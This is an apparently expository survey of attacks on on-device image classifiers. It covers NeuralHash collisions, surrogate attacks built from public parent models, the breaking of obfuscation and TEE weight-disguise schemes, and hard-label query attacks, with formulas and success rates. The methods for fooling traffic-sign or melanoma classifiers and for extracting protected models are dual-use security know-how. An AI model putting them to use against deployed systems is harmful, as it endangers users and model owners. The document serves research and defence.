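The best-known extraction of this kind was done publicly, on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a 96-bit number, or hash. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would use NeuralHash to check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a database of known child abuse images. Apple trained the network to give the same hash to resized or lightly edited copies of a picture, and different hashes to different pictures.

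About two weeks later, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar announced that a version of NeuralHash was already present in iOS 14.3 under obfuscated names, and published a way to convert it to ONNX. Within a day, other people had used the converted model to make a collision, in which a picture of a dog and a patch of grey noise had the same hash. Someone could in principle use collisions to make harmless pictures match the database. An attacker with the model's gradients can also alter a picture until its hash changes.

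Apple replied that this was a generic version and not the final one. It also said that an account would need about 30 matches before anyone at Apple looked at it, and that Apple's servers would first check the matches with a second, private hash function. Extraction couldn't reveal the second function, because no phone contained it. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022 without launching the system, after objections mostly about privacy and surveillance.

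### Attacking through a public parent model

Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, found a way around the missing gradients that needs no conversion. Few app developers train a model from scratch. Many use transfer learning, in which they take a public model already trained on a large collection of pictures and retrain its last layers for a new task. The public parent model is available in a format that supports gradients.

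The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker extracts the app's model and compares its structure with the models in a public library, TensorFlow Hub, to find the parent.
2. The attacker compares the weights layer by layer. The longest unbroken run of identical layers shows how much of the parent the developer left alone.
3. The attacker retrains the parent in the same way, but only to tell two classes apart, such as stop signs and some other sign. This is the surrogate.
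4. The attacker makes adversarial examples with the surrogate's gradients and tries them on the app.

For the first step, Huang and Chen calculate the similarity of two models as

similarity = (L − d) / L

where L is the number of layers in both models together and d is the smallest number of layers that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one model into the other. They accept a parent at 0.8 or above. This is less strict than it sounds. Two models with 100 layers each can differ in 40 of them and still reach 0.8, and two with nothing in common score 0.5.

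In laboratory tests on traffic signs, examples made on the unmodified parent fooled the target 34% of the time. Examples made on the two-class surrogate succeeded 72% of the time, or 78% when the second class was the one the target most often confused with the first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, the corresponding rates were 6%, 14% and 24%. Each figure comes from 50 pictures of a single class, so small differences between them mean little.

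Huang and Chen then tested the attack on real apps. Among 63,112 apps from Google Play, they found 394 with models in the TensorFlow Lite format, and 53 of these used a retrained version of a public model. The attack worked at least once on 38 of the 53 (71.7%), but its success rate for individual pictures varied. An app for recognising skin cancer misclassified 47 of 50 altered pictures of melanoma, an app for traffic signs 38 of 50 stop signs, and an app that reads banknotes to blind people 28 of 50 notes.

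Some of the 15 failures occurred because the app had no file naming its classes, so the attackers couldn't choose a target. Others occurred because the attackers couldn't find enough pictures, for instance of prostate cancer, to train the surrogate. Hidden weights don't explain the failures, but the sample contained only models that Huang and Chen could extract and run, so it can't show how well encryption would have worked.

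The attacker also has to get an altered picture onto somebody else's phone. Someone checking a mole has no reason to deceive their own app, and Huang, Zheng and colleagues call control over another user's input a strong assumption. The attack is more realistic when the phone's owner benefits from a wrong answer, or when someone else supplies the input, as with SafetyCore.

Huang and Chen suggest encrypting the file of class names and disguising the layer names, which would make the parent harder to identify. They also suggest that developers train several models from different parents and combine their predictions by vote. Voting doesn't depend on secrecy, although an attacker who identified all the parents could presumably prepare one example against all of them.

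### Obfuscation and binding

Encryption protects a model only until the app uses it, so researchers have tried to make the decrypted model hard to understand or useless to a thief. Huang, Zheng and colleagues compare the main tools.

ModelObfuscator rewrites the model file in ways that confuse tools that read it. It replaces meaningful layer names, moves the weights out of their usual place, disguises the structure, and adds connections and layers that don't affect the output. Its developers later showed that an attacker could still recover the model by watching it run, and built DynaMO in response.

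DynaMO changes the weights and couples randomly chosen layers so that one layer undoes the change in another. In a simplified version, the first weight of the stop-sign classifier is 3, but the file stores it as 6 and a later step halves the result, so the classifier's answers stay the same. Someone who copies the 6 from the file has the wrong weight.

CustomDLCoder removes the model file by turning the model into C and C++ code, which the developer compiles into the app. An attacker then has to reverse-engineer machine instructions, which is harder than opening a data file, but specialised tools exist. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that one of them, REDLC, recovered 18 common models from compiled code with 99% accuracy. REDLC worked on the output of a standard compiler, TVM, so its result may not carry over to CustomDLCoder. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a newer decompiler for compiled models.

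MMGuard binds a model to its app by scrambling the weights so that they work only with a key derived from the app's and the owner's digital signatures. A competitor who copies the model file into another app gets useless answers. When the app starts, MMGuard also checks that nobody has altered the model.

| Tool | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | Structural similarity fell to 0.67 | About 1% more time per answer, about 20% more memory, 3.2 to 59.8 MB added to the app |
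| DynaMO | Weights that an attacker could extract fell from 98.76% to 52.52% | 28.1% more memory |
| CustomDLCoder | No model file left to find | The developer must build and ship the model as compiled code |
| MMGuard | Stolen or altered models stopped working | 50% to 69% longer start-up, 449 milliseconds on average; automatic protection failed on 6 of 43 apps |

The costs are modest for a recent phone, though a quarter more memory could rule out DynaMO on a small embedded device.

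### A hidden model still has to give the right answers

All of these tools are limited because the protected model must still compute the right answer on hardware that the attacker controls. Huang, Zheng and colleagues point out that the hidden weights and layers must come together at some moment during each calculation, when an attacker watching the device can record them. MMGuard's checks also run on the phone, so an attacker can study their code and try to remove it.

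For adversarial examples there is a further problem, because the attacker doesn't need the original weights. Let f be the original model and g the obfuscated one. If they give the same outputs for every input, they also have the same gradient:

g(x) = f(x) for all x  ⇒  ∇ₓ g(x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

In the simplified DynaMO example, the stored weight is 6 and a later step halves the result. Raising the first input by 0.01 therefore raises the score by 0.01 × 6 × ½ = 0.03, as it did with the original weight of 3. An attacker who differentiates the whole calculation gets the correct gradient without learning that the stored weight was changed.

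The practical difficulty for the attacker is rebuilding the entire obfuscated calculation, including any non-standard layers, in software that computes gradients. This can take skill and time, and may deter someone who relies on ready-made tools. But the attacker only has to succeed once for each version of the model, and one who gives up can still use the model's answers to construct an attack.

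Attackers can also use a model without extracting it from the app. DeMistify, an automated tool, finds the parts of an app that prepare an input, run the model and return the answer, then runs them on inputs the attacker chooses. It can get past restrictions such as licence checks. Tsiatsikas and colleagues report that it worked on 1,250 of 1,511 apps (82.73%). The attacker gets unlimited inference access even when the weights stay hidden, but does not get gradients.

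### Why most defences are against theft

These tools make more sense as protection against copying. A company that has paid to train a model wants to stop competitors from using it, and scrambling the model or tying it to an app may well do that.

Research on defending on-device models also focuses more on theft and related misuse than on adversarial inputs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works on models that run on devices, apparently 17 papers on attacks, 44 on defences and 10 earlier surveys. Six of the attack papers concern adversarial inputs, but they found no defence paper that addresses them. Four attack papers and 27 defence papers concern theft and related misuse. Those 27 make up 61% of the defence papers, although the review's abstract gives the share as half and its conclusion as two thirds.

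The count of zero overstates the gap somewhat. The search for defence papers used terms such as "obfuscation", "trusted execution" and "privacy-preserving", but not "robustness" or "adversarial training". Research on making models harder to fool usually applies to any model, wherever it runs, so a search for work on devices would miss much of it. The review also describes one defence, FakeNN, as a response to both theft and adversarial attacks, but counts it only under theft. Huang, Zheng and colleagues list adversarial attacks among those that obfuscation mitigates.

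The count of attacks is probably too low as well. The review sorts each paper by its main technique, so it files REOM under theft even though its purpose is to make adversarial examples.

Even with these corrections, developers have little evidence about how hiding a model affects an attacker who wants to fool it. The published figures for ModelObfuscator and DynaMO measure how little the hidden model resembles the original and how many weights an attacker can extract. A more useful test would count how many altered pictures still fool the app when the attacker knows which tool the developer used.

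## Running the model inside protected hardware

Software obfuscation fails against a patient attacker because the model must eventually be in usable form in memory that the attacker can read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of the device whose code and data nothing else on the device can read, not even the operating system. If the hardware works as intended, the model can run on the attacker's own phone without the attacker being able to copy it.

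### From encrypted file to answer

The details differ between chips, but protecting a model this way takes four steps:

1. **Isolation.** The chip sets aside memory for the TEE and refuses requests for it from ordinary software. TrustZone, the TEE in most phones with Arm processors, can fence off eight continuous blocks.
2. **Attestation.** The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code in the TEE and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The model's owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code they expect. This is their evidence that the right code is running on a real TEE.
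3. **Key release.** The owner sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. The encrypted model itself can sit in ordinary storage.
4. **Inference.** An app passes an input to the TEE. The code inside runs the decrypted model and passes back only the answer.

TEEs usually protect a device's owner from malicious software, but here they protect a company's secret from the owner. Such designs assume that the owner controls the operating system, the apps, the graphics chip and all ordinary memory.

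In return, the model's owner has to trust the manufacturer, the firmware that enforces the isolation and all the code inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, add a third party, trusted by both the model's owner and the user, to supply the TEE's software image. They also note that TrustZone systems have had serious vulnerabilities. Phone makers therefore restrict what runs there, often excluding the graphics chip and allowing little memory. OP-TEE, a common operating system for TrustZone, offers 32 megabytes, less than a third of what ResNet-50 needs for its weights.

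### The whole model inside

The simplest design puts everything in the TEE. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models on a small Arm board. Llama-3-8B has eight billion weights and takes up about 8 gigabytes even after they are rounded to lower precision. A naive version spent 11.6 seconds on loading and other preparations. It then took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) because it could use only the main processor.

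TZ-LLM removes most of this delay in two ways. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the TEE can load and decrypt the next ones while it computes with the current ones. The TEE also uses the board's neural processor, a chip designed for this arithmetic, through a driver of about 1,000 lines. The full driver, which has roughly 60,000 lines, stays outside the TEE, so there is much less code to trust.

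Models running in TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than the same models running unprotected, and produced later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The unprotected version used the same loading method, so the slowdown comes mostly from the TEE. App developers probably couldn't adopt the design on their own, since phone makers decide what runs in TrustZone.

Abdollahi and colleagues tested a newer Arm technology, the Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which can put a whole virtual machine in protected memory and change the amount of memory as needed. Eight models, the largest with 1.1 billion weights, needed 17% to 22% more processor instructions than in an unprotected virtual machine. No hardware with CCA existed at the time, so they counted instructions in Arm's simulator and did not measure running times.

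### Only the sensitive parts inside

Other designs protect part of the model and leave the rest on the faster, untrusted processor. Early designs protected whole layers, either the first few, the last few or some in the middle.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, choose individual tensors, the blocks of weights that make up a layer. They score each tensor by multiplying two quantities. One is how much changes to its weights reduced the loss in training. The other is

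1 − cos( f(private), f(public) )

Here f describes which parts of an input the tensor responds to, and cos measures similarity and equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A tensor that behaves as it did in the public model scores zero, since the attacker can download it anyway. The designers then simulate a theft and protect enough tensors to keep the stolen copy's accuracy within about one percentage point of the accuracy an attacker would get against a fully protected model.

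TensorShield ran 5.85 times as fast on average as designs that protect every layer, and up to 25.35 times as fast. Its security depends on the simulated thief, whose queries amount to no more than 1% of the training data. Someone who holds the device can send far more queries, and the unprotected tensors might help them.

### Disguised weights outside

The third design sends all the heavy arithmetic to the untrusted processor, but with altered weights. It relies on the fact that most of a neural network's work is matrix multiplication, y = xW, where x is a layer's input and W its weights. The TEE can scale and shuffle the columns of W in advance, let the graphics chip multiply by the result, W′, and then undo the changes in the answer. It also adds a random mask m to the input, so that the graphics chip doesn't see x:

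y = ( (x + m)W′ − mW′ ) · Π⁻¹ · D⁻¹, where W′ = W · D · Π

D multiplies each column by its own secret number, and Π shuffles the columns. A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show it:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights, W | (3, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Columns multiplied by 2 and 3 | (6, −2) | (3, 6) |
| Columns swapped, giving W′ | (3, 6) | (6, −2) |

For the input x = (2, 1), the correct answer is xW = (5, 4). The protected calculation goes as follows:

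1. The TEE adds the mask m = (4, 7) and sends out (6, 8).
2. The graphics chip multiplies this by W′ and returns (66, 20).
3. The TEE subtracts mW′, which is (54, 10), and gets (12, 10).
4. It swaps the two numbers back and divides them by 2 and 3, which gives (5, 4).

With n inputs and n outputs, the graphics chip does n² multiplications for each input, while the TEE's work grows only in proportion to n, except for computing mW′. That also takes n² multiplications, but most designs do it beforehand.

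Most of these designs return to the TEE at every layer for the steps that aren't matrix multiplications. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2025) disguises those steps too, so each inference enters the TEE only twice, at the start and at the end. It also multiplies the weights by dense random matrices on both sides, which mixes the columns instead of only scaling and shuffling them. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) saves protected memory by building large masks out of a few small factors.

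*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) splits the filters of an image model into parts, adds decoys, and uses the trusted execution environment to recombine the real parts. The paper is a draft that still contains placeholder text, so its figures are provisional.

| System | Design | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | Whole model inside | 5.2% to 28.3% longer wait for the first token |
| Arm CCA experiment | Whole model inside | 17% to 22% more instructions, on a simulator |
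| TensorShield | Sensitive parts inside | On average 5.85 times as fast as protecting every layer |
| Amulet | Disguised weights | 2.8 to 4.8 times the unprotected running time |
| LoRO | Disguised weights | 1.49 times the running time, against 112 times with everything inside |
| MirageNet | Disguised weights | 71% of the baseline's speed, against 56% for an earlier scheme, GroupCover |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the models, devices and baselines differ. Still, LoRO's figure of 112 for a fully protected model is so far above TZ-LLM's small overhead that most of the slowdown probably comes from running without a fast processor. If TEEs can routinely use neural processors, developers will have much less reason to leave any of the model outside.

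### Why a public parent model breaks the disguise

The private model is often a fine-tuned version of a public one, as it was in the phone apps that Huang and Chen attacked. This undermines designs that protect only some layers. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can combine the exposed layers with the public model's layers, used in place of the protected ones, and recover much of what the TEE was supposed to hide. A little training on the target's answers brings the combined model closer to the original.

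Disguised weights have a similar problem. Tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so each column of private weights still points in almost the same direction as the matching public column. Scaling a column changes its length and shuffling changes its position, but neither changes its direction. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, based an attack called ArrowMatch on this. It compares directions with

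cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a.

Suppose that the public parent of the two-column layer had the columns (2.9, −1.1) and (1.1, 1.9). The attacker can see W′ on the graphics chip and calculates:

| Public column | Similarity to (3, 6) | Similarity to (6, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| (2.9, −1.1) | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| (1.1, 1.9) | 0.998 | 0.20 |

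The two high values reveal the swap. Shrinking each disguised column to the length of its public partner gives about (2.94, −0.98) and (0.98, 1.96), close to the private weights (3, −1) and (1, 2). ArrowMatch then refines the lengths by training on a small number of the target's answers.

Wang, Dong and colleagues tested the attack on five disguise schemes, using text and image models. The stolen copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made by an attacker who had only the target model's outputs. For unprotected models the figure was 1.70, so the schemes provided almost no protection.

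As a remedy, *Game of Arrows* proposed ArrowCloak, which also adds a multiple of one secret vector v to every column, so that the directions change:

w′ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke this scheme in August 2026, in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. Every column contains some of the same v, so a standard technique for finding the dominant direction in a matrix can estimate v. The attacker removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns, then matches what remains. On three classification tasks, the rebuilt models gave the same answer as the originals for 94.39% to 99.54% of inputs, which is close enough to give an attacker nearly everything a white-box attack needs. Rebuilding the models required no queries.

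Liu and colleagues found a flaw in the argument that came with ArrowCloak, which claimed that breaking it was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. The argument needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but it instead rewrote ArrowCloak to look like a Learning with Errors problem.

Adding more secret vectors weakens the attack. With 512 of them, a rebuilt text classifier agreed with the original only 48.05% of the time, which is no better than guessing on a two-way task. But the TEE then has to store and correct for all 512, which is the kind of work the design was meant to avoid. It isn't clear whether the same attack would work on LoRO, whose masks also come from a limited set of factors.

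Some schemes fail even if the attacker has no public model. Calculating mW′ for every input takes a lot of computation, so many systems store a few masks with their mW′ values and mix them in random proportions. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed why this is unsafe. If a system stores only one mask m, for instance, an attacker could submit the same input twice and subtract one masked version from the other. The input cancels out, leaving a multiple of m. With more stored masks, the attacker needs more observations. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of Llama-3-8B in about six minutes.

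The published security scores may overstate the protection. MirageNet's draft reports that thieves with the disguised weights did only 0.56 times as well as an attacker who had only the model's answers, and LoRO reports 0.94. A thief who can also query the model could ignore the weights and do as well as that attacker, so a score below 1 probably means that the test used a weak attack.

### How much does hiding the weights conceal?

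Abdollahi and colleagues measured the benefit of a TEE with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular example was in the model's training data. The attack threatens privacy and doesn't fool the model, but it gives some idea of how much an attacker learns from the model's internals beyond what its answers reveal.

The attack works because models tend to behave differently on examples they were trained on, often with more confidence. The attacker trains a shadow model on similar data, where they know which examples were in the training set, and uses it to teach a second model to spot the difference. They could also use the loss and gradients for each example when the model was exposed, but saw only the top label when it was shielded.

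The experiment used two image classifiers, three datasets and three sizes of shadow dataset, making 18 comparisons. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Exposed, average success | Shielded, average success |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.6% | 64.1% |
| ResNet18 | 81.3% | 76.5% |

The paper reports an overall reduction of 8.3 percentage points, but the figure from its detailed results is 8.6, because the paper's ResNet18 average leaves out one comparison. The effect varied widely. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, shielding cut the attacker's success rate from 83.9% to 50.0% in one test. In three of the 18 comparisons, the attacker did better against the shielded model, by up to 10.6 points. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them, so those three results reflect weaknesses in the white-box attack more than any effect of the TEE.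 Even with the weights hidden, ResNet18's outputs still revealed a good deal of information to the attacker.

### Attacks on the hardware

All of these designs assume that the TEE is secure. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on the current server TEEs from Intel and AMD. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist can build the equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic with a logic analyser. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes about three minutes (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025).

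The memory traffic is encrypted, but deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. An attacker can build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. When a TEE signs something, the order in which it looks up stored values depends on the secret key, so the attacker can work out the key without decrypting anything.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign a false statement that any program was running in a genuine TEE. They also passed the attestation for Nvidia's protected graphics chips while running the work without protection. They extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

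A forged attestation is worse for a model's owner than a leak from one program, because the owner releases the decryption key to anyone who passes the attestation check. An attacker with a stolen attestation key can therefore forge an attestation and obtain the model.

Two related attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, also use interposers but work only on DDR4, an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM's interposer actively changes memory access by making two addresses lead to the same place in memory, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, and the attacker uses the overlap to extract secrets.

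AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for the product. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also considers them out of scope and has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on current processors with an update. An older Intel TEE for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write, but Intel has since dropped that technology from consumer devices.

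The suggested workaround is to use TEEs only in physically secure places, such as a large cloud provider's data centre, and to check that the machine is there. This may suit a company renting servers, but it doesn't help when the attacker has the device.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that uses only software. The attacker exploits a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware, which lets them run code on the built-in security processor and read the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys.

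These results are for servers and don't carry over directly to phones. Phone makers often mount the memory on top of the processor, which leaves no slot for an interposer. But TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption, so someone who tapped the connection might read the weights directly. TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks for this reason and leaves defending against them to future hardware.

### The model still answers

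Even if none of these attacks worked, the device's owner could still query the model without limit. Mao and colleagues say that Amulet doesn't try to stop query-based attacks, which need only a model that functions normally. Zhang and colleagues describe the field's goal as downgrading white-box attacks to ones that rely on the model's answers.

The code inside a TEE can make those attacks somewhat harder. Amulet returns only the top label, not the confidence scores, which limits the attacker to hard-label attacks. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could build in an expiry date or a maximum number of inferences, which would limit queries even on an offline device. But the limit has to be high enough for ordinary use, and a camera that processes 30 pictures a second makes 2.6 million inferences a day.

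The TEE also cannot control what is in front of the camera. Abdollahi and colleagues note that their design protects the model but not the source of its input, a gap that matters most in uses such as driving. A perfect TEE would therefore address the attacks in both white-box cells of Valentin's table, but not those in the open cell, where the attacker works from the model's answers and changes the scene.

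## Finding adversarial inputs from the model's answers alone

A model that returns only its top label, such as "stop sign", still gives the attacker one answer per query, even if everything else about it is hidden. Small changes to the input usually leave the label the same. The label does change at some distance from the original input, and that distance depends on the direction in which the attacker alters the input. Hard-label attacks measure or compare these distances.

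### The distance to a different answer

Let x be the original input, y its correct label and F the model's top label. A direction v is a list with one number for each input value, and the attacker moves the input along it by a distance r. In the notation of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, the smallest distance at which the answer changes is

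g(v) = min { r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y }

If every entry of v is +1 or −1, r is also the largest change to any input value, so the attack succeeds once the attacker finds a direction with g(v) no larger than the size limit ε.

The attacker measures g(v) by binary search. They find a distance at which the answer is wrong, then try half that distance. If the answer is still wrong, it changes somewhere closer to the original input, and if it is right, somewhere farther away. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1,024 of the starting distance. The method assumes that the answer changes only once, which is true of a linear classifier. A neural network's answer may change more than once, and the search may then find a crossing that isn't the nearest one.

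The toy stop-sign classifier had weights 3, −2, 4 and −1 and gave a score of 0.20. Lowering all four inputs by r reduces the score by 4r, so the answer changes at r = 0.05. An attacker can find this value of r without seeing the weights or the score.

### Comparing directions instead of computing a gradient

The attacker can now improve the direction by reversing one sign at a time and keeping each reversal that shortens the distance:

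| Trial | Direction for inputs 1 to 4 | g(v) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | down, down, down, down | 0.050 | |
| Reverse input 1 | up, down, down, down | answer never changes | Undo |
| Reverse input 2 | down, up, down, down | 0.025 | Keep |
| Reverse input 3 | down, up, up, down | answer never changes | Undo |
| Reverse input 4 | down, up, down, up | 0.020 | Keep |

The final direction is the one that the fast gradient sign method computes from the weights. For a linear classifier with score s and weights w,

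g(v) = s / −(w · v)

whenever w · v is negative. The shortest distance therefore belongs to the direction that lowers the score fastest, and the signs of the gradient give that direction. A neural network behaves like this only approximately, and only over small distances.

Comparing two directions takes fewer queries than measuring both. If the current direction reaches the boundary at distance r, the attacker submits x + r·v′ once, where v′ is the new direction. Again assuming a single crossing, a wrong answer means that the boundary is no farther away along v′, while a correct one means that it is farther. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, use one such query to learn whether a small random change to the direction lengthens or shortens the distance. Adding up many of these results gives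 an approximate gradient of g.

### The cost of measuring every pixel

An attacker could also measure how far each input value must move, on its own, to change the answer. On the toy classifier, the answer changes if the attacker lowers input 1 by 0.067, raises input 2 by 0.10, lowers input 3 by 0.05 or raises input 4 by 0.20. The reciprocals of these distances are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 4 : 1, which gives the attacker the weights up to a common factor and is a first step towards copying the model.

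A linear classifier for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If the boundary lies within the searched range for each value, an attacker who uses ten queries per value needs 1,505,280 queries, ignoring the extra query or so per value needed to find whether to raise or lower it. This takes about 4.2 hours on the attacker's own device at 100 inferences a second, and about 4.1 years through an online service that allows 1,000 queries a day.

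The assumption favours the attacker, because changing one value of one pixel in a photograph rarely changes the model's answer. But the estimate is far too high in other ways, because the attacker doesn't need exact weights, or even all the signs, and can test thousands of pixels together.

### From a million queries to a few dozen

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective hard-label attack on neural networks that classify ordinary photographs. The attack starts from a picture the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and changes it in small random steps. It keeps a step if the picture moves closer to the original photograph and the model's answer stays wrong.

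On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack made about 1.2 million queries per picture before it stopped improving. Its final alterations were about as small as those of gradient attacks, one of which needed only 7 runs of the model and 37 gradient computations. An attacker who only wants the alteration to be hard to see can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture looked clearly like a cat to people but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

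The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures as well. Their attack finds the boundary by binary search, submits B small random changes u₁ to u_B around that point, and computes

(1/B) · Σ φ_b u_b

Here φ_b is +1 if the answer to probe b was wrong and −1 if it was right. The sum points towards the probes that fooled the model and away from the others, so it estimates the gradient's direction. The attack steps in that direction, returns to the boundary and repeats. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that work without the weights, reports that HopSkipJump beat the Boundary Attack on handwritten digits with the same number of queries, including against several defences.

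Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, derived how accurate the estimate is. For n input values, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

1 / √( 1 + (n − 1) / (0.64·B) )

where 1 would be a perfect match. With 150,528 input values, 1,000 probes give a cosine of only 0.065, and 10,000 give 0.20. If the attacker changes the picture in blocks so that only 3,072 numbers vary, 1,000 probes give 0.41, measured against the best direction that such blocks allow.

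Later attacks exploit this by changing blocks of pixels together. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) drops the gradient estimate and reverses signs as in the table above, but for half the picture at a time, then a quarter, then an eighth. This works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at a shared distance instead of measuring each one precisely.

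Liu, Zhang and colleagues improved the starting point with DPAttack, which breaks the original picture into spatial frequencies, much as JPEG compression does, and builds a pattern with more noise in the frequencies that vary most across the picture. This takes no queries and relies on models tending to be sensitive to the same frequencies. With this start, the median distance to a wrong answer on ResNet-50 was 0.069, compared with 0.533 for the uniform start that RayS uses. The attack then reverses signs in groups that follow the pattern's patches.

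Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks against ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures, with a perturbation size limit of 0.05. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded within each query budget.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0 | 16.5 | 22.5 | 55.0 |
| 100 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 49.5 | 66.0 |
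| 500 | 20.5 | 70.5 | 87.5 | 92.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.5 | 89.5 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| 5,000 | 21.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The limit of 0.05 is about three times the 4/255 that Croce and colleagues use for ImageNet, and a tighter limit would require more queries. The test may also understate HopSkipJump's effectiveness. Its success rate in the test hardly changes after 500 queries, but in experiments by Xu and colleagues, its alterations were still shrinking at 10,000 queries.

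Even so, DPAttack's successful attacks took 180 queries on average with the largest budget, and half of them took 39 or fewer. An attacker could make 180 queries in less than two seconds at 100 inferences a second, or in a little over four hours at 1,000 a day. On four commercial image-labelling services, the same attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of pictures at the 0.05 limit, with a median of 21 to 23 queries.

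### Forcing a particular wrong answer

Targeted attacks are much harder, mostly because the attacker struggles to find any direction that leads to the chosen class. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried directions from an ImageNet picture towards a random picture of another class, and 0.5% of them reached the class the attacker wanted. The share rose to 10% when the second picture belonged to that class.

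GuidedRay therefore starts with a picture of the target class, rotates, crops or recolours it to generate varied directions, and tests each direction with one query until it finds one that works. It then refines that direction with the RayS method. The next table compares its success rates, from 1,000 trials per dataset, with those of DPAttack.

| Attack | Dataset | Size limit | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
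|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, untargeted | ImageNet | 0.05 | 92.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| GuidedRay, targeted | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| GuidedRay, targeted | CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| GuidedRay, targeted | ImageNet | 0.2 | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to a fifth of its range, which is likely to be visible. RayS without the new start never succeeded on ImageNet within 5,000 queries. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet was much higher, at 77.4%, when the attacker had 30 examples of the target class instead of one.

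Xu and colleagues limit the straight-line distance (p = 2) instead of the largest change, so their results aren't directly comparable. Against Inception-v4, an ImageNet classifier, their untargeted attack reached an average distance of 3.92 after 10,000 queries, compared with 11.65 for HopSkipJump. Spread evenly over the picture, these distances are about 2/255 and 6/255 per colour value. Their targeted attack averaged 15.37, compared with 32.95 for HopSkipJump.

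The untargeted attack on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, succeeded on 30.7% of ImageNet pictures within 10,000 queries, with a distance limit equivalent to about 8/255 per value. Using two surrogate models to make starting guesses for the gradient raised the rate to 78.8%. An attacker who can combine queries with a surrogate may therefore do much better than one who has only the model's answers.

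### How much of the gradient an attacker needs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved that a block-by-block search such as RayS approaches the fast gradient sign method, the one-step gradient attack, if its errors stay small. The final direction v satisfies

sign(∇J) · v ≥ ( ‖∇J‖₁ / G ) · (1 − ϖ)

Here ‖∇J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and G is an upper limit on any single entry. The term ϖ accounts for errors from rounds in which the search didn't pick the most influential block. The left side equals n, the number of input values, if all the signs are right, and zero if half are.

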